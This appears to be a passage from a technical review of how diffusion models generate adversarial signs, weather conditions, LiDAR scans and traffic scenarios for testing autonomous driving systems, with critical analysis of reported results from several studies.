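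Other defences check whether the content of a sign makes sense. Sato and colleagues used text recognition to look for the word "STOP". This caught 92% of the DeepFloyd IF images whose text had been altered, with 4% false alarms. The detection rate could fall to around 40% when another feature had been altered instead, presumably because the word was still there. Ma and colleagues tested a defence that compares an image's meaning with the detector's label. It caught the images without lettering but missed those with it. They consider closer attention to text the most promising direction, since an attacker would then have to make the sign more recognisable to people as well.

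If a car stored a sign in memory only after a longer period of consistent detection, a brief false detection would matter less. But the car would also have fewer separate chances to register a genuine sign, so attacks that hide signs would become easier, according to Wang, Xie and colleagues' formulas.

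## Weather, LiDAR and whole-image changes

A printed sign changes a small part of a camera image, but nightfall changes every pixel, and fog also affects LiDAR. Diffusion models can imitate changes that affect everything a sensor records. If the change is untargeted, the tester picks a condition such as night or autumn and checks whether the driving system copes with it. Targeted changes use the system's errors to steer the generator, and the result need not match a named condition.

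### Editing a scene without moving the road

Editing an existing image is attractive because testers can reuse its labels. For example, changing the scene from noon to midnight doesn't change which way the road bends. DeepRoad, a GAN-based method from 2018, turned sunny driving images foggy or snowy, but it first needed a collection of images of each condition. Pretrained diffusion models need only the image and a text prompt.

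In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of editing camera images from a driving simulator:

- Instruction editing gives a model the image and a command such as "change season to autumn". Too much weight on the command distorts the road, and too much weight on the image leaves the edit barely visible.
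- Inpainting keeps the road and repaints everything else. The simulator knows which pixels are road, so the mask is exact.
- Inpainting with refinement then applies partial diffusion to the whole picture, at a noise level of 50% and with an edge map of the original as a condition. This blends the old road into its new surroundings, but the road can shift again.

*AutoMT* (2025) edits recorded images with similar tools, using masks to add objects and instructions to change the weather. Editing each frame separately would cause flicker, so it edits one image and uses a video model to generate the remaining frames.

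To catch invalid edits, Baresi and colleagues use a validator that runs a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel, on the original and edited images. It scores how closely the two road areas match, from 0 to 1, and rejects any edit that scores below 0.9. They then showed people 108 image pairs, half of which the validator had accepted, and asked whether the road was the same. People reached a clear verdict on 87 pairs. By those verdicts, the validator had rejected 16 valid edits and accepted 3 invalid ones.

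Baresi and colleagues report the second error as 3% of all 87 pairs. For a tester, the more useful figure is the share of accepted images that are invalid, which is 3 of 51, or 6%.

The correct driving action can also change when the road keeps its shape. Baresi and colleagues left out rain and snow because a slippery surface may require different steering, although they kept "winter". *AutoWeather4D* (2026) converts Waymo driving video to fog, midnight, rain or snow. Its evaluation measures whether objects stay in place and penalises invented content, but allows snow cover and wet reflections. This makes the evaluation more suitable for checking bad-weather video, but it still cannot establish how the car should drive in those conditions.

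### Failures under edited conditions

The diffusion models took 0.9 to 2.2 seconds per image, too slow for closed-loop simulation, and successive images could differ a lot. Baresi and colleagues therefore trained a small GAN to imitate the edits for each condition. It takes 12 milliseconds per image and lengthens a test by 2%. The simulator still computes the car's motion, so any lane departure results from the simulator's physics rather than from a generated video.

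They tested four lane-keeping models under nine conditions and counted collisions and lane departures. The totals below are sums of their published counts for each strategy.

| Strategy | Edits the validator rejected | Realism in human ratings | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | 48% | Lowest | 411 |
| Inpainting | under 1% | Middle | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 12% | Highest | 92 |

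The 600 failures are about 20 times the 31 found under the simulator's built-in conditions, but the edited set also contained many more conditions. Over two thirds of the failures came from the least realistic images. Baresi and colleagues found that these images were also the furthest from the training data, and acknowledge that they may simply mislead the driving models.

Sunny, summer and afternoon scenes serve as an accidental control because they resemble the models' training data. They still produced 69 failures. When a model leaves its lane in an edited sunny scene, the cause is probably the editing rather than the sunshine. Dust storm, forest and night scenes produced 363 failures, so the condition does seem to matter, but the editing presumably caused some of those too.

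Retraining provides the best evidence that the edits are useful. Models retrained with edited images added to their training data failed 35% less often on average under conditions produced by the simulator rather than by editing.

Baresi and colleagues also tested the method in CARLA on InterFuser, an end-to-end driving model that uses three cameras and a LiDAR. Editing the camera images exposed 25 red-light violations and 3 collisions with vehicles, compared with none before the edits. In this experiment, the validator also checked pedestrians, vehicles, signs and traffic lights. But it compares only the area each class covers, so it would presumably not detect an edit that turned a red light green. The 25 violations would need to be checked by hand to rule this out.

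### Searching for dangerous weather

A generator can choose a simulator's weather settings instead of editing images. Tu et al. (2026), in *Risk-aware diffusion model for generating extreme weather scenarios and safety evaluation*, trained a diffusion model on Chinese weather-station records. Each sample is a list of 13 numbers, including wind speed, temperature, humidity and rainfall, and CARLA renders the scene that matches them.

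In each round of the search, the model generates weather, a random forest (a predictor that averages many decision trees) estimates how risky each sample is, and the riskiest samples go to the simulator. The simulator's collision and route-completion figures then train the forest and the generator for the next round. The driving system can be a black box. Tu et al. also describe the predicted risk as a term in the generator's loss, but a random forest supplies no useful gradient, so the search presumably finds risky weather mainly through selection and retraining.

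Three reinforcement-learning planners had collision rates of 25% to 30% in the generated weather, compared with 17% to 22% with an unguided diffusion model and 8% to 12% with the baseline. The predicted risks are weaker evidence because they come from the same kind of predictor that selected the samples. They are also inconsistent. Tu et al. report that the highest predicted risk for the unguided model is 0.53, but also that 13.6% of its samples are above 0.6.

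The larger problem is that the weather itself is implausible. The average wind speed in the generated samples is 35 m/s, which is hurricane force, and few operators would allow automated driving in such wind. Average rainfall is 21 mm per hour at an average humidity of 71%, although heavy rain normally comes with nearly saturated air. The physical check described by Tu et al. keeps each quantity within limits, but the combination can still be physically impossible.

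The collision rates do not separate the effects of poor visibility from those of poor grip. Tu et al. acknowledge that CARLA's camera and LiDAR models are not fully accurate, and they assume that weather changes the car's behaviour in a consistent direction.

### Steering LiDAR scans towards errors

Rain and snow weaken and scatter laser pulses, which changes the positions and brightness of the returns. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) combines a physical model of these effects with a GAN. *WeatherGen* (2025) uses a diffusion model to learn the effects from real scans in fog, snow and rain. Its scans resembled real ones more closely than earlier hand-written simulations did. Both methods aim to reproduce weather and do not take any perception network's mistakes into account.

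Bouras, Makris and colleagues (2026) do use those mistakes, in *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis*. They target two segmentation networks, CENet and RangeNet++, which label every cell of a range image as car, road, building and so on. The generator is a latent diffusion model conditioned on a map of such labels from SemanticKITTI, a collection of annotated LiDAR scans, so it produces a new scan to match known labels.

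After each ordinary denoising step, which gives the code $z^{\text{plain}}_{t-1}$, the attack adds a push:

$$z_{t-1}=z^{\text{plain}}_{t-1}+s\,\frac{g_t}{\lVert g_t\rVert},\qquad g_t=\nabla_z\mathcal{L}(z)\big|_{z=z^{\text{plain}}_{t-1}}.$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the segmentation network's average error against the map over all labelled cells. Dividing by the length of the gradient gives every push the same size $s$. The gradient passes through the decoder and the segmentation network but not through the denoiser, so each step takes little computation. The pushes begin only halfway through denoising, when the scene has taken shape, because the segmentation network was not trained on noisy scans. The sampler adds no random noise, so running it from the same starting noise without the pushes gives a clean scan for comparison.

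The attack needs the gradients of one network, in this case CENet. RangeNet++ is used as a black box to test whether the errors transfer. Bouras and colleagues measure accuracy by mean intersection over union, which divides the overlap between predicted and labelled cells by their combined area for each class, then averages over the classes. They measure realism by the Fréchet range image distance (FRID), a version of the Fréchet inception distance for LiDAR scans, where lower is again better. FGSM and SegPGD are conventional attacks that change the finished clean scan cell by cell within a fixed budget. FGSM takes one step and SegPGD takes 20.

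| Attack | Accuracy drop, CENet | Accuracy drop, RangeNet++ | FRID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 106.9 |
| Guided diffusion, $s=3$ | 26% | 19% | 98.6 |
| Guided diffusion, $s=6$ | 47% | 40% | 108.6 |
| Guided diffusion, $s=10$ | 64% | 58% | 136.1 |
| FGSM, smallest budget | 54% | 46% | 109.8 |
| SegPGD, smallest budget | 53% | 22% | 106.9 |
| SegPGD, middle budget | 92% | 60% | 107.8 |

The strength $s$ clearly controls the damage, and the errors transfer well. Bouras and colleagues emphasise that SegPGD at its smallest budget transfers only half as well as their attack at $s=6$. At the middle budget, however, SegPGD does more damage to both networks at a slightly better FRID. Even single-step FGSM beats $s=6$ on both networks at nearly the same FRID. The remaining advantage of diffusion is that its scans look smooth at high strength, whereas the conventional attacks leave visible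 noise.

The percentage drops are also measured from very low scores. On clean generated scans, CENet scores 9.2 out of 100 and RangeNet++ 18.9, so the 47% drop takes CENet from 9.2 to 4.9. Bouras and colleagues attribute the low scores to the networks having trained on real scans, and argue that a relative drop isolates the effect of the attack. They also point to common classes, which have higher clean scores. For cars at $s=6$, CENet falls from 42 to 6 and RangeNet++ from 69 to 31. The attack does have a real effect on generated scans, but a network that fails on most classes before the attack is a poor subject for a robustness test, and the drop on real scans could be quite different.

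### Whether a real LiDAR could receive such a scan

A generated range image is always possible in a weak sense, because any grid of distances describes some arrangement of surfaces around the sensor. A real scan must meet two further conditions. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes each point as a location plus the intensity of the return, and a grid of distances has no intensities. The next scan, taken from a slightly different position, must also show the same surfaces. FRID compares collections of single scans, so it tests neither condition.

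Such a smooth change across the scene would be hard to produce with known physical attacks. Jamming with rapid pulses leaves nearly random points, according to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026). *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) notes that injecting false points requires precise aim and timing, which is hard to sustain against a moving car, and that specially made objects affect only a limited area. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) finds that the usual limits on the size and smoothness of such objects do not ensure that they can be built, and that researchers have paid little attention to their reflectivity.

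An attacker who controlled the sensor's software could send the perception network any scan. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* is about malware of this kind. Such an attacker could delete the car ahead from the scan, and would have little use for a diffusion model except to avoid suspicion.

These scans are best treated as hints for testers. If small changes to the shape of a car's rear make CENet miss the car, the next step is to look for real vehicles with that shape. Until someone finds them, the failure has been shown only for digital input.

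### Adversarial Flow Matching

In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) attacked the camera images of end-to-end driving models. They tested TransFuser, which combines cameras with LiDAR, and SimLingo, which passes the image through a language model before planning a path. Both contain a Transformer, a type of network that computes how relevant each part of its input is to the others.

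The attack starts from an existing image. It encodes the image and runs the flow backwards to find the noise code $z$ that would generate it. It then perturbs both the code and the velocity, and generates the image again in one step:

$$z_{\text{adv}}=(z+\delta_z)-\big(u(z+\delta_z)+\delta_u\big).$$

Here $u$ is the average velocity over the whole path from data to noise, so subtracting it once turns noise back into data. The search adjusts $\delta_z$ and $\delta_u$, within limits, to change the Transformer's internal features as much as possible. It gives extra weight to the lower part of the image, where the road is, and to the regions that the Transformer relies on most. It does not try to cause a particular manoeuvre. Each generation takes one step, but the search repeats it 50 times, which takes about 6.7 seconds per image.

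Zeng and colleagues call the attack "gray-box" and write that the attacker needs to know only that the target contains a Transformer. But in their threat model, the attacker also has access to that Transformer's gradients. The attacker does without the target's gradients only in the transfer tests, where an image made using one model is given to the other. The table gives open-loop success rates, where an attack succeeds if the predicted path leads to a collision, leaves the road or departs too far from the lane. PGD is the pixel-level method on which SegPGD builds, DiffAttack uses diffusion, and NCF changes colours.

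| Attack | On TransFuser (complex / common scenes) | On SimLingo (day / night) | SimLingo to TransFuser | TransFuser to SimLingo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85% / 92% | 95% / 97% | 8% | 51% |
| DiffAttack | 61% / 60% | 60% / 59% | 13% | 48% |
| NCF | 7% / 15% | 32% / 25% | 9% | 45% |
| Adversarial Flow Matching | 69% / 88% | 87% / 86% | 13% | 47% |

Every method transfers poorly to TransFuser, which contradicts the claim that any Transformer will work. Transfer to SimLingo looks better, but SimLingo may be reacting to almost any alteration of these images. NCF succeeds 45% of the time on SimLingo even though it hardly affects TransFuser, the model it was optimised against. Passing the images through the autoencoder without an attack would be a useful control.

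In a closed-loop test, Zeng and colleagues altered one frame in ten while SimLingo drove ten routes in CARLA. SimLingo completed every route without the attack, but under attack its average route completion fell to 17% and its off-road figure rose from zero to 40%, the highest of any method. DiffAttack reduced completion further, to 5%, but mostly by making the car stand still. Each altered frame takes 6.7 seconds to generate, which is workable in a simulator that can be paused but too slow for a moving car. Zeng and colleagues suggest ways around the delay but did not test them.

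The method's strong point is how well it preserves image quality. For SimLingo in daylight, structural similarity to the original was 0.96, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.80 for PGD. However, these scores are computed automatically. *SCOOTER* tested other attacks, including diffusion-based ones, on human viewers and disputed the claim that they were imperceptible.

### Whether the original label still applies

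All of these tests count an output as wrong if it differs from the label or driving decision for the scene before the change. If the change also altered the right answer, the system may have been correct. This problem is least serious for Adversarial Flow Matching, which keeps the image close to the original and the road in the same place. It is most serious for the LiDAR attack, where the label map exists before the scan is generated and the guidance rewards any departure from it, including turning a car into something that is no longer shaped like a car. The largest change in a single cell was close to 2, which is the full range if the values run from −1 to 1 as usual. The low scores on clean scans raise the same doubt, since they could also mean that the generator does not follow its label map closely.

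One way to check whether a generated image still matches its intended label is to ask people. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that majority votes matched the intended label for 99% of adversarial scene images made with a GAN. This is reassuring for simple labels such as "kitchen", but people cannot easily label 65,000 cells of a LiDAR scan. Automatic realism checks are no substitute for human judgement, because they test whether an image resembles the training data and overlook whether its label has changed. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) chose human assessors over these checks for that reason.

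Another reply is that a few invalid cases do no harm. This depends on how good the system is. Suppose that 6% of accepted images are invalid, as in the survey by Baresi and colleagues, and that the system "fails" on half of those. If it also fails on 20% of the valid images, about 14% of all failures found are false. If it fails on only 2% of the valid images, 61% are false. Real data point the same way: *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) cites a human study in which failure-inducing inputs were more often invalid when the system under test was of high quality. A validator that suffices for a weak lane-keeping model may thus be inadequate for a commercial one. (A closed-loop test is more forgiving, since one bad frame will seldom push a car out of its lane.)

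Metamorphic testing does not require an exact label. The tester states how the output should respond to a change, for example that adding fog must not make the car speed up, and looks for violations. AutoMT works this way, as does *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), which applies light diffusion edits to images for a steering model. Such rules can cover rain and snow, which Baresi and colleagues had to exclude. They are also much looser than labels, so a car that slows down in fog but still hits the vehicle in front passes the test.

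## Adversarial vehicles in traffic simulation

Testing a planner in simulated traffic requires no image labels, because the simulator registers collisions directly. Collisions are hard to generate, though, because recorded driving contains very few, and a diffusion model trained on it mostly reproduces drivers who keep their distance.

A diffusion model trained on ordinary driving can still produce dangerous driving because the individual movements in a crash are often ordinary. Lane changes, for example, are common in any driving dataset and become dangerous when another car is in the gap. The model mainly uses guidance to make an ordinary movement happen in the wrong place at the wrong time.

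### Guidance from a learned predictor

Xu and colleagues presented DiffScene at a workshop in 2023 and published the full version in 2025. In the main experiments it controls a single adversarial vehicle and guides that vehicle's trajectory $\tau$ towards a high value of

$$J(\tau)=w_s\big(-D(\tau)+\lambda\,\mathbb{1}[\text{collision}]\big)+w_f\,r(\tau)-w_c\sum_t|v_t-v^\ast|.$$

The part in brackets is the safety objective. It rises as the smallest distance $D$ between the two vehicles shrinks, and a collision adds a bonus $\lambda$. The functionality objective $r$ is the share of the route that the ego vehicle fails to complete, so the adversarial vehicle is also rewarded for blocking the road. The last term is the constraint objective, which keeps the adversarial vehicle's speed $v_t$ close to a normal speed $v^\ast$. The weights $w_s$, $w_f$ and $w_c$ set the relative importance of the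 three objectives.

Guidance requires the gradient of $J$, which is hard to obtain because both $D$ and $r$ depend on how the ego vehicle reacts in CARLA, and the collision bonus jumps from zero to its full value. Xu and colleagues therefore trained a separate network to predict $J$ from the trajectory alone, and used its gradient. For each of three traffic situations, they generated 5,000 trajectories with the unguided diffusion model, calculated the true $J$ for each trajectory, trained the predictor on 4,000 and tested it on the rest.

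Using a predictor allows the driver under test to be a black box, but it requires thousands of simulated runs. The predictor learns only from unguided trajectories, so it may misjudge the more aggressive ones that guidance produces. Such errors would make attacks fail, but they would not make failed attacks look successful, because Xu and colleagues counted the final collisions in CARLA.

At each denoising step, DiffScene moves the mean along the predictor's gradient several times and replaces the first state with the vehicle's real starting state. Xu and colleagues varied the number of moves from 0 to 30. More moves produced more collisions but made the paths differ more from normal driving.

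DiffScene generates the adversarial vehicle's whole trajectory all at once. The vehicle follows this path even if the ego vehicle brakes or swerves during the test. Some crashes may therefore happen only because the adversarial vehicle doesn't react, where a human driver would have braked.

DiffScene learned ordinary driving from 6,995 trajectories produced in CARLA by reinforcement-learning drivers rather than people. To measure naturalness, the team compared its generated paths with the paths that another reinforcement-learning driver took when controlling the adversarial vehicle. DiffScene's paths were closer to this reference than those of the competing methods, which shows that they resemble simulated driving, but not necessarily human driving.

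### Tests on three reinforcement-learning drivers

The three situations come from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's crash typology: a crossing where two vehicles negotiate who goes first, a vehicle running a red light, and a right turn. Xu and colleagues tested drivers trained with three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, SAC, PPO and TD3. None of the drivers collided in ordinary traffic.

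DiffScene's scenarios had an average collision rate of 85% at a crossing, 87% with a red-light runner and 79% in a right turn. STRIVE, an earlier method that searches the latent code of a VAE, reached 72%, 73% and 53%. A rule-based generator for CARLA had a higher rate than STRIVE in the right turn, at 68%.

DiffScene's scenarios also worked about equally well on all three drivers, although Xu and colleagues had generated them against a substitute SAC driver. The standard deviation across drivers was 8 to 15 percentage points, compared with about 50 for one of the search-based methods. The drivers seem to share weaknesses. However, they had all trained in the same ordinary traffic, which gave them little training in handling a car that does not give way, so their collision rates of around 80% are a poor guide to how a commercial planner would do.

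The adversarial vehicle drove close to normal speed only 38% to 47% of the time, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the time a car needs to accelerate from a standstill. Lu, Azam and colleagues (2024), in *Data-driven Diffusion Models for Enhancing Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Traffic Simulations*, object that the speed term suppresses variety, because it applies at every moment and so pushes a vehicle that has reached the target speed towards zero acceleration. They instead constrain the average speed over the whole trajectory and add an objective that rewards changes of speed and direction. On its own, this objective often sent vehicles off the road, so they combined it with a term for staying on the road. The objective may also produce erratic driving on the road, which the added term does not prevent.

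### Fine-tuning a driver on generated scenarios

If generated scenarios expose real weaknesses, training on them should improve a driver. Xu and colleagues tested this for the SAC driver at the crossing. They used 80% of each method's scenarios for fine-tuning and pooled the remaining 20% from all methods into a common test set. Each version of the driver trained for 500 episodes with three random seeds.

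| Scenarios used for fine-tuning | Collision rate on the common test set | Share of route not completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 36% |
| Adversarial reinforcement learning | 82% | 27% |
| STRIVE | 76% | 29% |
| AdvSim | 75% | 30% |
| CARLA's rule-based generator | 37% | 15% |
| Adversarial trajectory optimisation | 33% | 13% |
| Learning-to-collide | 32% | 32% |
| DiffScene | 26% | 11% |

The driver completed more of its route than before, so it did not become safer by refusing to move. Most of the fine-tuned drivers also had no collisions in ordinary traffic. In STRIVE, by contrast, tuning a rule-based planner at first made it worse on ordinary scenes.

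The table supports training on crossing conflicts in general more than it supports diffusion. The rule-based generator already reduced the collision rate from 90% to 37%, and DiffScene's lead over the next best method is 6 percentage points. When averaging the collision rates, Xu and colleagues excluded results with more than 70% of the route incomplete. This prevents a stationary car from counting as safe, but it could affect the ranking.

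The test scenarios come from the same generators and use the same kind of crossing as the training scenarios, so the driver may have learned to handle this one conflict without becoming more careful elsewhere. Testing the fine-tuned driver on the red-light and right-turn scenarios would be an easy way to check.

### Closed-loop attacks

In Safe-Sim, the adversarial vehicle can change its plan when the ego vehicle reacts, for example by braking. Every half second of simulated time, the planner under test chooses the ego vehicle's path, and a diffusion model generates several candidate trajectories for each surrounding vehicle in 100 denoising steps. The simulator keeps the lowest-cost candidate for each surrounding vehicle and moves all vehicles forward, and the next round of planning starts from the resulting situation.

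Chang and colleagues guide each surrounding vehicle towards a low value of

$$J=\rho\,(J_{\text{coll}}+J_v+J_{\text{ttc}})+J_{\text{route}}+J_{\text{Gauss}}.$$

The weight $\rho$ turns a normal vehicle into an adversarial one. The main adversarial term is

$$J_{\text{coll}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}d(t),$$

where $d(t)$ is the distance between the adversarial and ego vehicles at moment $t$ of the planned trajectories. Lowering this sum brings the cars together. The published formula has a minus sign in front of the sum, which would drive them apart under the paper's own update rule, so the sign is presumably a misprint. DiffScene rewards only the closest approach, whereas this term adds up the distance over the whole plan. It therefore also favours a vehicle that stays close to the ego vehicle for a long time.

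The term $J_v$ controls the relative speed of the two vehicles, and $J_{\text{ttc}}$ controls the time to collision:

$$J_{\text{ttc}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\tilde t_{\text{col}}^{\,2}(t)}{2\lambda_t}-\frac{\tilde d_{\text{col}}^{\,2}(t)}{2\lambda_d}\right).$$

Here $\tilde t_{\text{col}}$ and $\tilde d_{\text{col}}$ are the time and distance to a collision if both vehicles keep their current velocity, and $\lambda_t$ and $\lambda_d$ set how quickly the effect fades. Each moment contributes nearly −1 if a collision is imminent and nearly 0 if it is remote. The exponential is almost flat for remote collisions, so this term has little effect until the distance term has brought the cars onto converging paths.

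The other two terms are regularisers, which keep the traffic plausible. $J_{\text{route}}$ penalises a vehicle for straying too far from its intended route, and $J_{\text{Gauss}}$ keeps the surrounding vehicles apart from each other:

$$J_{\text{Gauss}}=\sum_t\sum_{i,j}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lambda\,d_t^{ij}(t)^2+d_n^{ij}(t)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The distances $d_t^{ij}$ and $d_n^{ij}$ are measured along and across a vehicle's heading, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the zone in which the penalty matters. A $\lambda$ below 1 stretches the zone lengthways, which suits road traffic because a three-metre gap is normal between cars in adjacent lanes but dangerous between cars in the same lane.

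The adversarial vehicle's objective uses the ego vehicle's planned path, information that no real driver has. This helps the search find collisions, but some of them may require a coincidence that would be rare in traffic.

### Results for Safe-Sim

The adversarial vehicle collided with the ego vehicle in 43.2% of Safe-Sim's scenarios on nuScenes, using the rule-based planner from the STRIVE study. Chang and colleagues got 36.4% with STRIVE on the same planner and 18.2% with their re-implementation of DiffScene. These percentages are consistent with 19, 16 and 8 collisions in a test set of 44 scenes. If the test set was that size, Safe-Sim produced only three more collisions than STRIVE, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

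Safe-Sim's traffic was closer to recorded driving than that of STRIVE or DiffScene, with a deviation of 0.38 in acceleration and jerk, compared with 0.85 for STRIVE and 0.52 for DiffScene. The adversarial vehicle left the road in 11.4% of cases with both Safe-Sim and STRIVE. Chang and colleagues also applied Safe-Sim, trained on nuScenes, to nuPlan without further training. Its collision rate there was 80%, compared with 56.7% for DiffScene, which suggests that Safe-Sim does not depend closely on the roads in its training data.

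A separate experiment compared five planners. It recorded collisions with the adversarial vehicle and with the other surrounding vehicles separately.

| Planner | Collisions with the adversarial vehicle | Collisions with other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 49.3% | 58.2% |
| Behaviour cloning (learned by imitation) | 38.8% | 37.3% |
| Rule-based planner from STRIVE | 34.3% | 37.3% |
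| PDM-Closed (winner of the 2023 nuPlan challenge) | 26.9% | 50.7% |
| BITS (hybrid) | 16.4% | 19.4% |

Chang and colleagues attribute the high rate for the Intelligent Driver Model to its focus on vehicles in or near its own lane, which means it can fail to react to a car approaching from the side. Such tests can find weaknesses like this one, which developers can understand and repair.

The study pays too little attention to the last column. Four of the five planners collided more often with vehicles that were supposed to drive normally than with the adversarial one, and for PDM-Closed the rate was nearly twice as high. The normal vehicles may be reacting to the adversarial vehicle and causing secondary crashes, or the traffic model may produce collisions on its own. Running the same scenes with $\rho$ set to zero for every vehicle would distinguish between these explanations. Without that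 control, it is unclear how many of the collisions guidance caused.

### The price of plausible attacks

Chang and colleagues also tested the method with different parts switched on and off, using adversarial vehicles they had selected beforehand. They ran each scene with three random seeds and measured how much the collisions varied within that scene.

| Guidance | Collision rate | Adversarial vehicle off-road | Variance of collision angle | Variance of relative speed | Variance of collision point |
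|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial terms only | 53.5% | 23.1% | 3.34 | 4.81 | 2.47 |
| With regularisers | 23.9% | 13.8% | 2.22 | 2.99 | 1.62 |
| With regularisers and partial diffusion | 29.0% | 14.6% | 3.10 | 1.96 | 5.44 |

The regularisers removed more than half of the collisions. In some of these, the adversarial vehicle probably cut across a pavement, so a tester would not need them. But the regularisers also prevented some collisions on the road, possibly because they keep the adversarial vehicle close to its intended route. Even if every vehicle that left the road had hit the ego vehicle, at least 30.4% of the unregularised scenarios would have ended in a collision on the road, compared with 23.9% of the regularised scenarios that ended in any collision.

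The deviation from recorded driving was 0.58 both with and without the regularisers. This score compares accelerations and jerk, so it does not measure whether a vehicle has left the road. A tester who relied on it alone would have no reason to use the regularisers.

In the last row, partial diffusion started from drafts that ran along the lane's centreline or were offset to either side by 2 (presumably metres). The variance of the collision point more than tripled, partly because the drafts had different offsets. The variance of relative speed fell by about a third, probably because the drafts follow similar speed profiles. To cover a range of both collision points and relative speeds, a tester would also have to vary the acceleration in the drafts.

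The weight of the time-to-collision term is another control. Increasing it from 0 to 2 raised the collision rate from 48.2% to 60.7% and the average relative speed from 2.45 to 3.78 m/s. The traffic became slightly less realistic, with the deviation rising from 0.76 to 0.81.

Chang and colleagues report two kinds of failure. In some scenarios, the adversarial vehicle crashes into a normal vehicle before it reaches the ego vehicle. In others, it hits the ego vehicle, but the planner is not at fault. They would like to generate more crashes that are the planner's fault, but the objective does not distinguish these from other crashes with the ego vehicle. A car that drives into the back of a stationary ego vehicle lowers $J_{\text{coll}}$ just as effectively as one that exploits a planning error.

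### A reward model that adapts to the planner

Safe-Sim uses the same formulas for every planner, whereas *AdvDiffuser* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2024) learns which manoeuvres cause trouble for a particular one. AdvDiffuser's generator combines a diffusion model that supplies realistic traffic with a much smaller reward model that supplies the gradient for guidance.

The diffusion model generates a latent code for each vehicle, and a decoder turns the codes into trajectories that obey a simple model of vehicle motion. When Xie and colleagues applied diffusion directly to trajectories, the best of ten samples ended hundreds of metres from the recorded positions, compared with 2.2 metres for the latent version. Safe-Sim does not use latent codes and does not have this problem, but like CTG it generates actions instead of positions.

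The reward model comes from reinforcement learning. Given the traffic context and the current mean of the latent codes, it estimates the total future reward, which counts collisions of the ego vehicle and subtracts a penalty for collisions among the other vehicles. It first learns from recordings in which a randomly chosen vehicle serves as the ego vehicle and replays its recorded actions. A short warm-up with the real planner then adjusts it. For every new planner that Xie and colleagues tried, the collision rate rose within 90 steps of interaction, without changes to the diffusion model.

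AdvDiffuser's attack was weak, with a collision rate of 11.0% against a rule-based planner on nuScenes, compared with 8.5% for replaying the recordings. STRIVE reached 10.3%, and AdvSim, which directly searches for harmful accelerations, reached 18.5%. AdvDiffuser's advantages were realism and speed. Only 0.27% of its background vehicles collided with each other, compared with 0.94% for AdvSim, and it ran at more than ten updates per second, while the two search methods, STRIVE and AdvSim, were too slow for real time.

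Xie and colleagues emphasise that AdvDiffuser transfers well between planners. AdvDiffuser's collision rate against the rule-based planner was 11.0% when its reward model was trained on that planner, and 11.0% or 11.5% when it was trained on one of two learned planners instead. AdvSim's collision rate fell by about an eighth in the same test, but at around 16% it was still higher than AdvDiffuser's. AdvDiffuser's stability is less impressive because its collision rate was low to begin with.

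### Guidance on a frozen traffic model

Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Traffic Simulation with Guided Latent Diffusion Model*, criticise AdvDiffuser (the two papers share an author) because a user cannot easily choose which vehicle attacks and each adversarial strategy needs its own trained classifier. They return to objectives written as formulas but keep the latent codes. Their encoder and decoder follow STRIVE's VAE and stay frozen, so only the diffusion model needs training.

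During generation, the method decodes the latent codes into trajectories at each of up to 20 denoising steps, computes the objectives, and passes the gradients back through the decoder. The gradient for the adversarial vehicle's code comes from the collision objective and from penalties for leaving the road or hitting bystanders. The gradients for the other vehicles' codes come only from penalties of this kind, so the collision objective does not steer those vehicles toward the ego vehicle. The method generates ten candidates and selects the best using its objectives and a check that the accelerations are physically possible.

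As published, the adversarial objective is zero unless the two vehicles are within a threshold distance of each other, so it has no gradient when they are further apart. The method presumably relies on a large threshold, choosing the vehicle that starts closest to the ego vehicle, or selecting among ten candidates.

The adversarial vehicle hit the ego vehicle in 38.2% of scenarios, compared with 24.7% for AdvSim and 22.7% for STRIVE. It left the road in 11.5% of cases, compared with 15.6% for AdvSim and 18.9% for STRIVE. Generation took 172 seconds on average, about half as long as with AdvSim and less than a third as long as with STRIVE.

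However, the adversarial vehicle hit other cars in 5.7% of cases, compared with less than 1% for both older methods. Chang and colleagues describe the same failure in Safe-Sim, and penalizing such collisions evidently does not eliminate them. The vehicle also accelerated harder than in the older methods. Peng and colleagues count this as a sign of a stronger attack, whereas the STRIVE paper treats gentle acceleration as evidence of plausibility.

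### Why the collision rates are hard to compare

Three of these studies ran STRIVE on nuScenes against a rule-based planner, as its creators had done. They got very different results for it.

| Study | Collision rate of STRIVE | Collision rate of the study's own diffusion method |
|---|---|---|
| Original STRIVE study | 27.4% | – |
| Chang and colleagues | 36.4% | 43.2% (Safe-Sim) |
| Xie and colleagues | 10.3% | 11.0% (AdvDiffuser) |
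| Peng and colleagues | 22.7% | 38.2% (guided latent diffusion) |

Safe-Sim is far ahead of AdvDiffuser in the last column, but most of that gap also appears in the results for STRIVE. The choice of scenes probably explains much of it, as the original study tested only scenes that looked likely to produce a collision. The studies also define collisions differently. Peng and colleagues count only collisions with one designated adversarial vehicle, and find almost none when they replay the recordings. Xie and colleagues count any collision of the ego vehicle, and find a rate of 8.5% from replay alone.

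DiffScene's results vary even more: 79% to 87% in its own tests, but 18.2% in Chang and colleagues' re-implementation on nuScenes. DiffScene used situations that typically precede crashes and tested drivers with no experience of them, whereas Chang and colleagues used recorded scenes and a planner designed to avoid collisions. They also had to adapt the method, and an adapted baseline often does worse than the original. STRIVE may have had the same problem in the DiffScene study, where its paths differed so much from normal driving that the adaptation may not have worked.

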